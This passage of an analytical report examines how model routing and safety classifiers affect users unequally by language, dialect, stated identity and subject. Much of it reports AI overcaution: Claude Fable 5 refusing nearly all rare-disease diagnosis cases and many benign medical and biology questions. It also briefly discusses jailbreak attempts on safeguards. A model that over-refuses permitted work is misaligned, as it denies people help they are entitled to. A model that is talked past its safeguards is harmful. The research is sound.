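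In African languages, a model's confidence can be almost useless for deciding which questions to escalate. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones on academic questions in 16 African languages. The AUC was 0.60, compared with 0.82 in English. To keep its error rate as low as in English, a model could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions, so a router with that goal would have to escalate the rest. Rescaling the probabilities does not help, because the questions stay in the same order when ranked by confidence.

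When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy matched that in the African languages, the gap in AUC almost disappeared. The language itself may therefore not be the cause. In any language, confidence seems to be least informative where a model is weakest. That would also explain the near-chance result on MMLU-ProX-Lite, where the small models answered only 15% to 21% of questions correctly.

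Two other studies support the general pattern. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) found that models' confidence on multiple-choice questions was better calibrated in English than in the other languages they studied, on every measure they used. Yao and colleagues (2026), cited by Grimbly, found that a single confidence threshold accepts English requests more often than requests in other languages. A cost router using such a threshold would keep English speakers on the small model more often, as happened on average in the four-language experiment.

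A router can also go wrong by learning from English alone. Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, trained predictors to estimate, before a model answers, whether it will solve a mathematics problem. When the predictors were trained only on English, the same score corresponded to different success rates in different languages. Even at the setting meant to maximise success, the router using these predictors solved 80.8% of problems across ten languages, compared with 85.9% for always using the best model. With predictors trained on the same number of examples spread over all ten languages, the router solved 86.6% and cost 13% less than always using the best model. The paper reports routing results only for the ten languages combined, so it does not show which languages' problems the English-trained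 router sent to the wrong model.

### A length-based router and non-standard English

Many routers estimate how hard a request is from the text alone. Koul (2026), in *Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing*, tested whether such a router handles two versions of the same text alike when only one is in standard English. The router had three tiers, from a weak model to a strong one. Koul set the boundaries by dividing a set of standard-English texts into thirds by length. Any text as short as those in the shortest third went to the weakest tier.

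The main test used 37,704 sentences by people learning English, each paired with a corrected version. The router sent the learner's sentence to a weaker tier than the correction in 1,272 pairs (3.4%) and to a stronger tier in 474 (1.3%). This imbalance is far too large to be chance, but both versions went to the same tier in about 95% of pairs.

A second test used short factual questions that software had rewritten in African American English and Indian English. Koul kept the 279 questions whose rewritten versions, according to Anthropic's Claude Opus, had the same meaning. In African American English, 68 questions moved down and 42 moved up. In Indian English, 101 moved down and 34 moved up. Moves in both directions were much more common than among the learners' sentences, probably because the questions are nearly the same length and a single word can push one across a boundary.

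English learners often leave out articles and prepositions, and African American English can omit auxiliary verbs, so that "when did X air" becomes "when X air". The two questions have the same answer, but a router that measures length rates the shorter one as easier.

Koul's control group suggests that the learner result somewhat overstates the effect. Among 988 pairs from native speakers, 20 originals went down a tier and 7 went up. The share that went down, 2.0%, was smaller than for learners, but the ratio of down to up was almost the same. Correcting a sentence seems to lengthen it whoever wrote it, so part of the learners' disadvantage probably comes from the comparison with edited text.

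The same writers could be routed in the opposite direction when the router used a different measure of complexity. The Flesch-Kincaid grade estimates how many years of schooling a text requires, based on the length of its sentences and words. A learner who leaves out a full stop turns two sentences into one long one, which raises the score. Using this score, the router sent 2,194 learner sentences to a stronger tier and 1,147 to a weaker one. It also moved 51 Indian English questions to a stronger tier and 11 to a weaker one.

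A router that treated high perplexity as a sign of difficulty would probably favour dialect speakers in the same way, by escalating their questions more often. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) found that rewriting questions in non-standard dialects raised their perplexity substantially, most of all in Singaporean English.

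Routers that learn from people's preferences between answers divide requests differently again. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025) tested several on requests that the weaker model could handle as well as the stronger one. One router sent every simple arithmetic and translation request to the stronger model, along with nearly all the simple coding requests. In a separate test, it sent only 20% of writing requests to the stronger model. Two commercial routers on Amazon's Bedrock service sent at most 32% of the simple coding requests to their stronger model. One service could therefore send a programmer's requests to the stronger model more often than another would, for reasons unrelated to how hard the requests were.

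### Accuracy at each tier

Koul also tested how accurately each tier answered the 279 questions:

| Tier | Standard English | African American English | Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, small enough for a phone | 19.7% | 19.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9% | 32.3% | 25.8%* |
| Claude Opus | 60.2% | 52.3%* | 48.4%* |

*Significantly different from standard English in the same tier.

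Claude was the most accurate model in every variety of English, but it also had the largest gaps between them. The smallest model got so few questions right in any variety that a gap would have been hard to detect. Koul kept only questions that Claude judged equivalent, which should have favoured Claude if anything.

Other studies have found similar gaps. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases* took questions that models had answered correctly in standard English and found that, on two benchmarks, accuracy was 5 to 20 points lower on the African American and Singaporean English versions. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested 34 open models on 190,911 variants of real writing requests and found that the least fluent prompts got substantially worse answers than the most fluent. The answers mirrored weaknesses in the prompts' vocabulary and rhetoric, but not their misspellings.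 Sending everyone to the stronger model would therefore not remove the disadvantage, although it would have given all three groups in Koul's test better answers.

Koul found no significant harm from the routing decision itself. Models answered 43.0% of African American English questions correctly at the tiers the router chose for them, and would have answered 42.3% correctly at the tiers it chose for their standard versions. For Indian English, the figures were 34.1% and 34.8%. Koul suggests that a stronger model would not have made a difference on the questions sent to lower tiers.

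This null result is weak evidence that routing is harmless. Koul describes the comparison as covering only the questions that moved down, but the percentages match whole numbers of correct answers out of all 279 questions, not out of 68 or 101. If they cover all 279, questions that stayed in place or moved up would hide most of the loss. In African American English, only 26 more questions moved down than up. Even if each move changed the chance of a correct answer by 20 points, overall accuracy would fall by only about two points, which is hard to detect in a sample this small.

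### When low confidence leads to the restricted model

A safety router that acted on the same signal as Hossen and colleagues' cost router would restrict the questions that the cost router escalates to the stronger model. On average, it would restrict 53% of Bangla questions, 52% of Urdu questions, 51% of Hindi questions and 44% of English questions. In the most unequal setting, Qwen3 on Belebele, it would restrict 28% of English questions and 55% to 59% of questions in the other three languages. English speakers would keep access to the stronger model most often, although they get it least often under cost routing.

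This is an inference from small open models that answered multiple-choice questions, and nobody measured it on a safety router. Du and colleagues' larger models showed a smaller difference in the same direction for Tamil, with 20% of requests falling below the English threshold, compared with 15% in English. The bigger uncertainty is whether low confidence in an answer goes along with low confidence about whether the request is dangerous. A model could have low confidence in its answer to a Bangla chemistry question while a classifier had high confidence that the question was safe.

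## Safety classifiers outside standard English

A safety router acts on the score a classifier gives a request, and that score can be too high or too low when the classifier has seen little of the language. Users whose harmless requests score too high lose the model they chose. When harmful requests score too low, the chosen model answers them. This error causes no needless fallbacks, but it leaves speakers of the language less protected, because anyone writing in it can more easily get help with a scam or a threat.

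A safety classifier that misses fewer harmful requests usually flags more harmless ones. But a classifier that can barely process Amharic, for example, may be unable to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in that language, and then both errors become more common.

### Over-blocking in Hindi and Thai

A classifier can learn to treat a language itself as a warning sign. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a classifier trained on English prompts and translations into dozens of languages. At first, its developers translated only the harmful prompts, so the classifier learned to associate non-Latin script with danger and rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. The developers then translated each harmful prompt together with a harmless one on the same topic, so that every language had both harmful and harmless examples.

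This reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The version released in July 2026 with 4 billion parameters wrongly flagged 60.7% of harmless prompts in the Indic group and 52.6% in the Southeast Asian group:

| Language group | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed | Harmful share of training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 16.1% | 0.3% | 45.4% |
| European and Semitic | 12.7% | 1.3% | 26.7% |
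| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 17.6% | 1.9% | 25.4% |
| Arabic script | 17.8% | 2.6% | 27.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 52.6% | 12.0% | 30.1% |
| Indic | 60.7% | 9.3% | 28.7% |

This test is hard. The same classifier flags 16.1% of the harmless English prompts in it, compared with an average of less than 5% across standard English benchmarks. Everyday requests would probably trigger fewer false positives in every language.

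The two highest rates, for the Indic and Southeast Asian groups, probably describe only Hindi and Thai, and they may not hold for Bengali or Burmese. If each language has equal weight, the group rates average to the reported 19.2% overall when Hindi is the only Indic language and Thai the only Southeast Asian one. PolyGuardPrompts, a public benchmark of 17 languages, has this mix, and the paper reports identical overall scores for it.

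Hindi and Thai are not especially rare online. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) classes both as medium-resource languages because each makes up between 0.1% and 1% of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages.

*HaloGuard 1.0* attributes the high rates to thin safety training, particularly a shortage of harmful examples in the two groups, but its own figures don't support this, and the cause remains unknown. Harmful examples make up a smaller share of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data, yet the classifier does far better in those languages. The non-English groups outside Africa also have similar amounts of training data per language, about 1.3% to 1.7% of the total. Script can't be the whole explanation either, since Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic don't use the Latin alphabet.

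The classifier has to get better at telling harmless Hindi prompts from harmful ones. Raising the threshold for Hindi would not be enough, because the classifier also misses more harmful prompts in Hindi than in English. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful Hindi prompts follow two bell curves of equal width. Raising the threshold until the classifier flagged only 16.1% of harmless Hindi prompts, the same share as in English, would increase the share of harmful Hindi prompts it misses from 9.3% to about 48%.

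### Small average effects on agent classifiers

Demirkiran and Ernstberger's *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (October 2026) found much smaller average effects. It tested safety classifiers, also called guards, that supervise AI agents as they carry out tasks such as sending emails on a user's behalf. Before each action, the classifier examines the user's request, the agent's work so far and the proposed action, and decides whether to block it.

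Demirkiran and Ernstberger took 1,220 such decisions, 868 of them about safe actions, and translated the user's request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. They left everything else in English, including the agent's notes, and the correct verdicts stayed the same. They also made trivial changes to the spacing of the English requests to measure how often each classifier changed its verdict when the meaning had not changed.

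Among five small general-purpose models used as classifiers, the false-positive rate rose by an average of 0.9 percentage points in the two low-resource languages, Swahili and Amharic. The miss rate rose by 0.9 points as well. These averages combine changes in opposite directions, as a selection of the Amharic results shows:

| Model used as classifier | Change in false-positive rate (points) | Change in miss rate (points) |
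|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | +5.0 | −1.7 |
| Gemma 4 12B | +2.8 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | −1.4 | +7.4 |
| Safiron 8B | −0.6 | +3.1 |
| ShieldAgent 7B | −3.8 | −1.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The number in most of the names is the model's size in billions of parameters. Size was a rough guide to the kind of error. Among models with at least 12 billion parameters, every statistically significant change was in false positives (safe actions blocked), and the large changes were all increases. Every significant increase in misses came from a model with fewer than 10 billion parameters. But some small models also blocked more safe actions, and ShieldAgent blocked fewer safe actions in all five languages than in English.

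Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts with and without the user's request, so it must have relied on the agent's notes and actions. The language of a request can't bias a classifier that ignores the request, but such a classifier also can't use the request to tell whether the user wanted an ambiguous action.

Errors clustered in a few requests. Nemotron 3.5 blocked 36% of the agent's steps when the user asked in English to see unread emails, and 93% when the user asked in Amharic. An Amharic speaker making that request would have found the agent nearly unusable, although the model's overall false-positive rate rose by only five points. The test contains 58 different requests, so a few of them can shift an average, and according to the paper, its margins of error are probably too narrow.

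The gap between the HaloGuard results and these comes largely from how much of the text was not in English. HaloGuard judged prompts written entirely in Hindi or Thai. The agent classifiers still received the agent's actions in English, and in about 60% of the steps the agent's notes restated the request in English, so they could often reach the right verdict without understanding the translated request. HaloGuard's test also drew on prompts researchers had assembled to challenge safety classifiers, while the agent test consisted of tasks such as banking, travel and office work.

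The HaloGuard test is closer to the situation of someone who types a question to a chatbot in Hindi, because the classifier may have no English text to rely on. The agent test is a better guide to products that work mostly with English documents. Neither test measured fallbacks on a deployed product, and the very high rates come from one family of classifiers in two languages.

### Harmful requests that get through

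In *SEALGuard*, Shan, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that some widely used classifiers err mainly by missing harmful prompts. They translated thousands of harmful English prompts into nine languages used in Southeast Asia, including Thai, Khmer and Chinese. The larger version of Llama Guard 3, Meta's open classifier, caught 58.8% of the harmful prompts in English and 49.6% in the other languages. For OpenAI's moderation service, the rate fell from 59.7% to 29.4%.

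Shan and colleagues report false positives only through each classifier's precision, the share of flagged prompts that were harmful, across all ten languages together. These figures imply that the larger Llama Guard and OpenAI's service flagged only about 1% to 3% of harmless prompts. The harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, easier to classify than HaloGuard's, and a pooled figure could hide a higher rate in one language. Even so, the main weakness of both classifiers was clearly that they missed harmful prompts.

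The smaller version of Llama Guard did no better than flagging prompts at random. It caught about 45% of harmful prompts in English and in the other languages, but only 36% of the prompts it flagged were harmful, the same as the share of harmful prompts in the whole test. The similar catch rates therefore don't show equal treatment.

Aziz and colleagues investigated why chat models answer harmful requests in low-resource languages. They tested three open models in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages. They refused only 9.8% of harmless prompts in low-resource languages, so the main problem with these models in those languages was too little caution.

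The researchers wanted to know whether the models failed to recognise harm or recognised it and answered anyway. They recorded a model's internal activity while it processed each prompt, as a long list of numbers h. From prompts in ten high-resource languages, they calculated the average activity for harmful prompts, μ_harmful, and for harmless ones, μ_harmless. The difference between the two averages gives a direction v, scaled to length one:

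v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / |μ_harmful − μ_harmless|

The harmfulness score of a new prompt, h · v, measures how far the activity it produces lies in the harmful direction. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. This separation was weakest in some low-resource languages, but it was still far better than chance. However, harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower than those in high-resource languages, so fewer reached the range in which the models refused.

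If a safety classifier's scores shifted in this way, it would miss more harm at a threshold chosen for English, though it could still rank requests fairly well. Recalibrating its scores for each language could then help a lot. HaloGuard's errors in Hindi are harder to fix because it ranks Hindi requests poorly.

Misses are sometimes more common in English than in other languages. Zhang and colleagues tested harmful prompts in ten languages on 61 configurations of commercial models, each a model with particular settings for how randomly it chooses words. Twenty-two configurations gave unsafe answers more often in English than in low-resource languages, and 20 of those were versions of Grok or DeepSeek. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The researchers checked whether Grok seemed safer only because it hadn't understood the prompts, but correcting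 for this changed its rates by less than one percentage point.

Misunderstanding matters more in some African languages. *TukaBench* (2026) tested harmless prompts in English and six African languages. The models often refused close to half of them, apparently in reaction to alarming words. The languages differed most clearly in off-target or incoherent answers, which were more common in the African languages. A test that counts any unhelpful answer as a refusal would therefore exaggerate how cautious a model is in these languages. It would also exaggerate how safe the model is, since garbled answers to harmful prompts would count as refusals too.

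### Predicting the error from the language

Different classifiers can make opposite errors on the same text. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) presents a test in ten African languages, built from scenarios set in the countries where people speak them. Each scenario had two harmless and two harmful prompts, and native speakers checked the labels and translations. The Llama Guard models and WildGuard, another open classifier, tended to miss harmful prompts, while the other specialised classifiers tended to flag harmless ones. Commercial chat models used as classifiers made far fewer errors of both kinds.

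Knowing that a user writes in Hausa or Thai isn't enough to predict whether a classifier will block too much or too little. *SEALGuard* and *HaloGuard 1.0* both tested Thai, and the classifiers in the two studies had opposite weaknesses. How a classifier was trained is a better clue. One trained mostly on English may not recognise harm in other languages, and one that has seen foreign text mainly in harmful examples may flag text because of its language.

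An increase in errors is easier to predict. Among the nine smallest usable classifiers in Demirkiran and Ernstberger's test, translation changed 1.5% of verdicts in French, 2.1% in German, 3.1% in Turkish, 4.2% in Swahili and 4.4% in Amharic, after subtracting the changes caused by spacing alone. HaloGuard's poor results in Hindi and Thai are exceptions to this pattern.

The router's threshold also affects which error users experience. When the threshold is low and scores are scattered, many harmless requests score above it. But if the classifier gave lower scores to all requests in a language, speakers of that language would have fewer fallbacks, and more harmful requests would get through. A provider can't know which effect is stronger without testing its own classifier in each language at the threshold it uses.

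### False positives on answers

A fallback can also begin partway through an answer, so errors in judging answers matter too. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) gave Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, roughly 250 harmless questions in each of four languages. Qwen3Guard, an open classifier, flagged 1.6% of the answers in English, 4.8% in Chinese, 5.6% in Korean and 10.4% in Swahili.

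Some of the flagged Swahili answers may have been unsafe, because a weak model can give a bad answer to a harmless question. But Qwen3Guard was also least reliable in Swahili. In a separate comparison, Swahili was the only one of the four languages where the classifier's agreement with human labels fell below the 80% minimum the researchers had set.

Nikkumbh and colleagues then trained Tiny Aya on harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese, without changing the classifier. The share of the model's answers to Korean prompts that the classifier flagged rose by 5.5 percentage points for harmless prompts and from 5.2% to 17.9% for harmful ones. Three native speakers from outside the team, who didn't know which version of the model had written each answer, confirmed that harmful answers had become more common, but the increase they found was about 40% to 75% as large as the classifier's.

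The classifier seems to have reacted partly to a change in how the model wrote Korean. A company that updates its chat model could therefore change the fallback rate for Korean speakers without changing its safety classifier or threshold.

### Blocks by commercial models

Azime and colleagues found a language gap on a commercial model with safety classifiers of its own. They needed a model to judge how other models had responded to their prompts, and some of the candidates blocked the task or failed to complete it. They retried each blocked judgement up to three times. The table shows how often no judgement came back:

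| Model used as judge | Harmless prompts, English | Harmless prompts, African languages | Harmful prompts, English | Harmful prompts, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.4% | 10.8% | 62.9% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 0% | 5.2% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

On Claude Fable 5, 12 of 350 harmless items in English were blocked or failed, compared with 40 of 370 in African languages. The difference is probably too large to be chance, but the researchers ended the Claude test early to save money, so the two sets of items may not match exactly.

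These figures are not fallback rates, because the count doesn't separate blocks by a safety classifier from refusals by the model itself or other failures. The model was also reading another model's response to a sensitive prompt, which is not how most people use Claude. But developers who haven't set up a fallback model receive a refusal when a classifier blocks a request, so some of the 40 might have been fallbacks if the requests had been made in Anthropic's own app.

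The other two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged every harmless item in every language, so a language gap isn't inevitable. However, Gemini blocked or failed on harmful items seven times as often in African languages as in English. A provider's count of fallbacks by language would be much stronger evidence about ordinary users than any of these figures.

### Dialect and style

Concern about dialect predates safety routing. Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that toxic language classifiers flagged African American English too often. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) reviews later research in which harm detectors disproportionately flagged text that resembled African American English, even when it didn't mention race. Differences in grammar and word choice could also change the classification when the intent was the same.

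A shortage of training data may be part of the problem. According to research that Haq and Saldías cite, African American Language makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets. Automated quality and toxicity filters worsen the shortage because they disproportionately remove text in the dialect. A biased toxicity filter can therefore leave later models with less of the dialect to learn from.

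In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found a related bias in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training to teach it to give answers people prefer. Reward models agreed with human preferences about four percentage points less often on texts in African American Language than on texts in mainstream English, and they frequently gave the African American Language texts lower scores. But reward models rate the quality of answers, not whether requests are dangerous, so this result doesn't show that current safety classifiers over-block the dialect.

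Demirkiran and Ernstberger came closer to testing non-standard English on current classifiers by rewriting their English requests in several styles, including casual language and text with typos. On average, rewording changed the verdicts of general-purpose models by at most 1.4 percentage points more than changing only the spacing did. Translation had a larger effect on every classifier that reacted at all.

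Style still mattered for some of the smaller models. Polite, wordy requests raised Qwen 3.5 9B's false-positive rate by 3.0 points and lowered Nemotron 3 Nano 4B's by 4.8. None of the styles was a dialect, so the test can't show whether speakers of African American English or Indian English get more false positives.

Translated training data might bias a safety classifier against informal language. Translation models tend to turn slang and short, rough messages into formal sentences. If this happens more to harmless examples than to harmful ones, the classifier can learn to associate informality with danger. HaloGuard's developers therefore told the translation model to identify and preserve each prompt's tone.

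### Stated identity

Users can also tell the model who they are. Haq and Saldías build on work by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who put short user biographies before multiple-choice questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 were less accurate and withheld information more often when the biography described the user as less educated, less fluent in English or living outside the United States.

Haq and Saldías compared the effects of stated identity and dialect. They asked two open models for one-sentence responses to Wikipedia texts about gender, race, religion or politics, changing the prompt around each text but not the text itself. In some prompts, the user claimed to be a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others, the user gave no biography and wrote the instruction in standard English, African American English or Singlish, a variety of English spoken in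 Singapore.

Of the two models, Qwen 3 never refused. Gemma 3 12B refused 7.5 percentage points more often when the user claimed to be Black than when he claimed to be White, and 1.8 points less often for the Singaporean profile than for the White one.

Only 38 of the 1,743 refusals were explicit, such as a statement that the model could not help. The rest were evasive replies, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt. These replies still force a user to try again, but many may reflect confusion about the task more than a judgement that the request was unsafe.

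Haq and Saldías also describe a "dialect jailbreak", in which dialect gets past a model's safeguards and refusals fall almost to zero, but their counts suggest that the fall came from leaving out the user's biography. With about 2,200 responses in each condition, Gemma gave 630 evasive replies when the user said he was Black, 116 when the instruction was in African American English, and 95 when it was in standard English with no biography. African American English therefore didn't reduce evasive replies compared with standard English. Singlish drew only 16 evasive replies, but each dialect appeared in only one fixed instruction, so the wording of that instruction could account for the difference.

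The experiment measured a chat model's replies, and a separate safety classifier might react differently to the same biography. The question matters for safety routing because Anthropic's classifiers check stored memory as well as the latest message. If a user once mentioned their race or nationality, that information could be part of the classifier's input when they later ask about something unrelated.

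## Subject areas and professions: biology and cybersecurity

Most of the evidence on languages and dialects comes from research models, so applying it to deployed products requires inference. There is direct evidence for subject areas, because Anthropic wrote them into the rules of a publicly sold product. When Claude Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, its safety classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for signs of distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competing model). Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next most capable model.

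In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported that fallbacks happened in under 5% of sessions on average and acknowledged that the safeguards were stricter than ideal. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Anthropic's Dianne Penn called the company "deliberately more conservative" at launch, so some legitimate scientific and security work could go to Opus.

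### Why the filters were so broad

Classifiers on earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer certain this was enough, because its models could now do real scientific work and well-resourced groups might want their help with dangerous research. In one test, models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a simple virus used to carry gene therapies into cells. Anthropic had not trained its models for this task, but the strongest ones did better than specialised protein models, and the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

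Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus until it could develop narrower safeguards. It later explained that waiting for those safeguards would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. People with biology questions thus bore much of the burden of releasing the model earlier for everyone else.

The cybersecurity classifiers covered offensive work in general, from scouting a target to moving through its network. This broad filter seemed to provide strong protection. In Anthropic's tests, it stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on such tasks. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past the safeguards, and found none, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

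### Averages and concentration

A fallback rate under 5% sounds low, but it could be spread evenly over all users or fall almost entirely on a few. Suppose 3% of sessions concern biology and 95% of those have a fallback, compared with 1% of all other sessions. The overall rate is then

0.03 × 95% + 0.97 × 1% = 3.8%

In this example, biology sessions account for three-quarters of the fallbacks, and people with biology questions almost never keep the model they chose. The average fallback rate of 3.8% doesn't show this, because it would be the same if every subject had that rate.

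What a person experiences depends on how often they ask about biology. With the same invented rates:

| User | Share of sessions about biology | Share of sessions with a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Office worker who sometimes asks about symptoms | 2% | 2.9% |
| Nursing student | 50% | 48% |
| Virologist | 90% | 86% |

A low average also partly reflects how few people ask about the guarded subject. If 95% of biology sessions did fall back, the average could stay under 5% only if biology made up less than about 5.3% of sessions. The launch figure came from early data, so the mix of subjects may have changed as more people used the model.

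Counting by session is also a problem because a session counts once whether it contains one fallback or thirty. Longer sessions also have more chances for a false positive. If each harmless request had an independent 0.25% chance of triggering a fallback, the chance of at least one would be 1% in a conversation of four requests and 39% in a programming session of 200.

### Medical questions before the August revision

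*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed outside test of the original biology safeguards. The researchers gave the model 6,845 questions from eight benchmarks after Anthropic restored access to it on 1 July, following a suspension in June. They counted refusals separately from wrong answers.

| Benchmark | Content | Questions | Refused |
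|---|---|---|---|
| RareBench | Diagnosing rare diseases from a patient's symptoms | 1,122 | 99.4% |
| PathVQA | Images of diseased tissue | 171 | 41.5% |
| PubMedQA | Research abstracts | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| MedQA | US medical licensing exams | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| MedXpertQA, text | Specialist medical exams | 2,450 | 12.4% |
| MedXpertQA, images | Specialist clinical images | 400 | 8.0% |
| SLAKE and VQA-RAD | Radiology images | 429 | 0% |

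The zero in the last row follows from the total, because the other benchmarks account for all 1,945 refusals. On the text benchmarks, Opus 4.8, the older Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the questions.

Students revising basic science would have been refused much more often than doctors asking about a patient's treatment. MedQA combines questions from Step 1 of the US medical licensing exam, which covers basic science, with questions from the more clinical later steps. Step 1 questions made up 92.3% of the refusals but 45.1% of the answered questions, which works out to a refusal rate of about 30% for Step 1 and 3% for the later steps. Similarly, about 29% of the specialist image questions in basic science were refused, compared with 4% in the other categories.

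These clinical questions got through far more often than Anthropic suggested when it said it launched Fable 5 with "almost all biology queries blocked". The exception was RareBench, which lists a patient's symptoms and asks for the ten most likely diagnoses. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases. Opus 4.8 refused none, and included the correct disease in its list 56.8% of the time.

Okonkwo and colleagues tested whether the refusals were caused by their wording, in which they had told the model to act as a clinical decision support system. They resubmitted the 1,115 refused cases to Fable 5 in plainer words, and it still refused 1,011. It refused 99.7% of one group of cases, mostly children with severe inherited disorders of metabolism, and 48.8% of another, which included many adults with autoimmune diseases. The paper reports these rates as results from the original wording, but the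 underlying counts add up to the 1,011 refusals in the second run.

The cause of the refusals remains unclear. Longer lists of symptoms did not make refusals more common, and cases that mentioned early death were refused at nearly the same rate as the rest. Cases with the same diagnosis could also have different outcomes. Of three patients with Marfan syndrome, a disorder of connective tissue, Fable 5 answered for two and refused for the third.

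These percentages show that one set of safeguards could treat two branches of medicine very differently. They don't give a fallback rate for doctors or students, because benchmark questions aren't a sample of what either group asks.

### App users and developers

Anthropic's launch documentation had led Okonkwo and colleagues to expect that Opus 4.8 would take over the refused questions, but they found no sign that it had. All 1,945 refusals were labeled as coming from Fable 5, and they concluded that no fallback had taken place.

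They were right, because the study reached Fable 5 through the API, the interface other companies' software uses to send requests to Claude, and developers have to set up fallbacks there themselves. Anthropic's *fable 5 fallback billing guide* and the 16 June version of its *Refusals and fallback*, which predates the study, told developers to add a setting that names Opus 4.8 as the second model. Without the setting, the refusal carries the name of the model that declined, as the researchers observed. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* confirms that the same flag led to an answer from Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's own apps.

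On MedQA, refusing questions with no fallback lowered Fable 5's accuracy far more than passing them to the weaker Opus 4.8 would have. Fable 5 scored 79.7% with refusals counted as wrong. It refused 222 questions and answered 36 incorrectly. All three other models, including Opus, answered the same 215 of these 258 questions correctly. At most 36 of the 215 can be questions that Fable 5 answered incorrectly, so Opus must have been right on at least 179 of the refused ones. If Opus had taken over every refused question and given the same answers again, the combined score would have been between 93.8% and 97.2%.

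A clinic's patients might therefore get an answer from Opus or no answer at all, depending on how a programmer configured the clinic's software. The November version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes several ways to get the configuration wrong. A refusal arrives as a technically successful response, so software that checks only for errors will miss it. Automatic fallback doesn't work for requests submitted in batches, and when an AI agent delegates work to other agents, each of them needs its own fallback setting. A newer default option simplifies setup by letting Anthropic choose the second model, but the developer still has to turn it on.

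Developers also pay for some refusals. Anthropic charges for a biology request that its classifier stops before any output, but not for a cybersecurity request stopped at the same point. It says that it measures few false positives in the categories it charges for, and that charging disrupts large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. But it doesn't count blocks on dual-use research as false positives, so a company working on a vaccine can pay for a harmless request that was refused.

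### The August revision

On 7 August, Anthropic narrowed the biology safeguards. It rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate guarded from allowed content, and described harmless uses in detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful material and dual-use research.

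A diagram in the announcement arranges requests from left to right in four bands: clearly benign, very likely benign, dual-use and clearly harmful. The classifier blocks everything to the right of a vertical line. At launch the line was far to the left, so the safety margin included many requests that were almost certainly harmless. The revision moved the line to the right, which made the margin smaller but kept the dual-use and clearly harmful bands blocked.

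Anthropic attributes the drop in fallbacks to a classifier that had become better at distinguishing benign from dual-use requests. Raising the threshold would also have reduced fallbacks, but it would have caused more misses. Miss rates on the same test before and after the change would show how much each contributed, but the body of the announcement doesn't report these rates or describe the test.

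Anthropic reported that the revision reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the 85% as a reduction for benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. These are different groups of requests, and even the broader claim could be true without any improvement for professional biologists.

Suppose 100 biology sessions originally produced 95 fallbacks. Ten of the sessions came from professional researchers, and all ten had a fallback, as did 85 of the other 90. An 85% reduction would leave about 14 fallbacks. If ten of those were still the researchers', about four would be left among everyone else. The rate for other users would fall from 94% to about 5%, while the rate for researchers would stay at 100%. The revision would have greatly reduced the total number of fallbacks, but researchers would have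 most of the remaining ones.

These numbers are invented, but their direction matches Anthropic's description. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered fallbacks, and Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists, but said that researchers in biology and chemistry would still be limited to Opus models. Physicists on the same plan had no such restriction for physics.

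By then, biology requests went to a better fallback model, Opus 5. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5 answers biology questions itself because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that field. A virologist who picked Fable 5 would therefore usually get the same model for virology as one who picked Opus 5.

### Security work and ordinary programming

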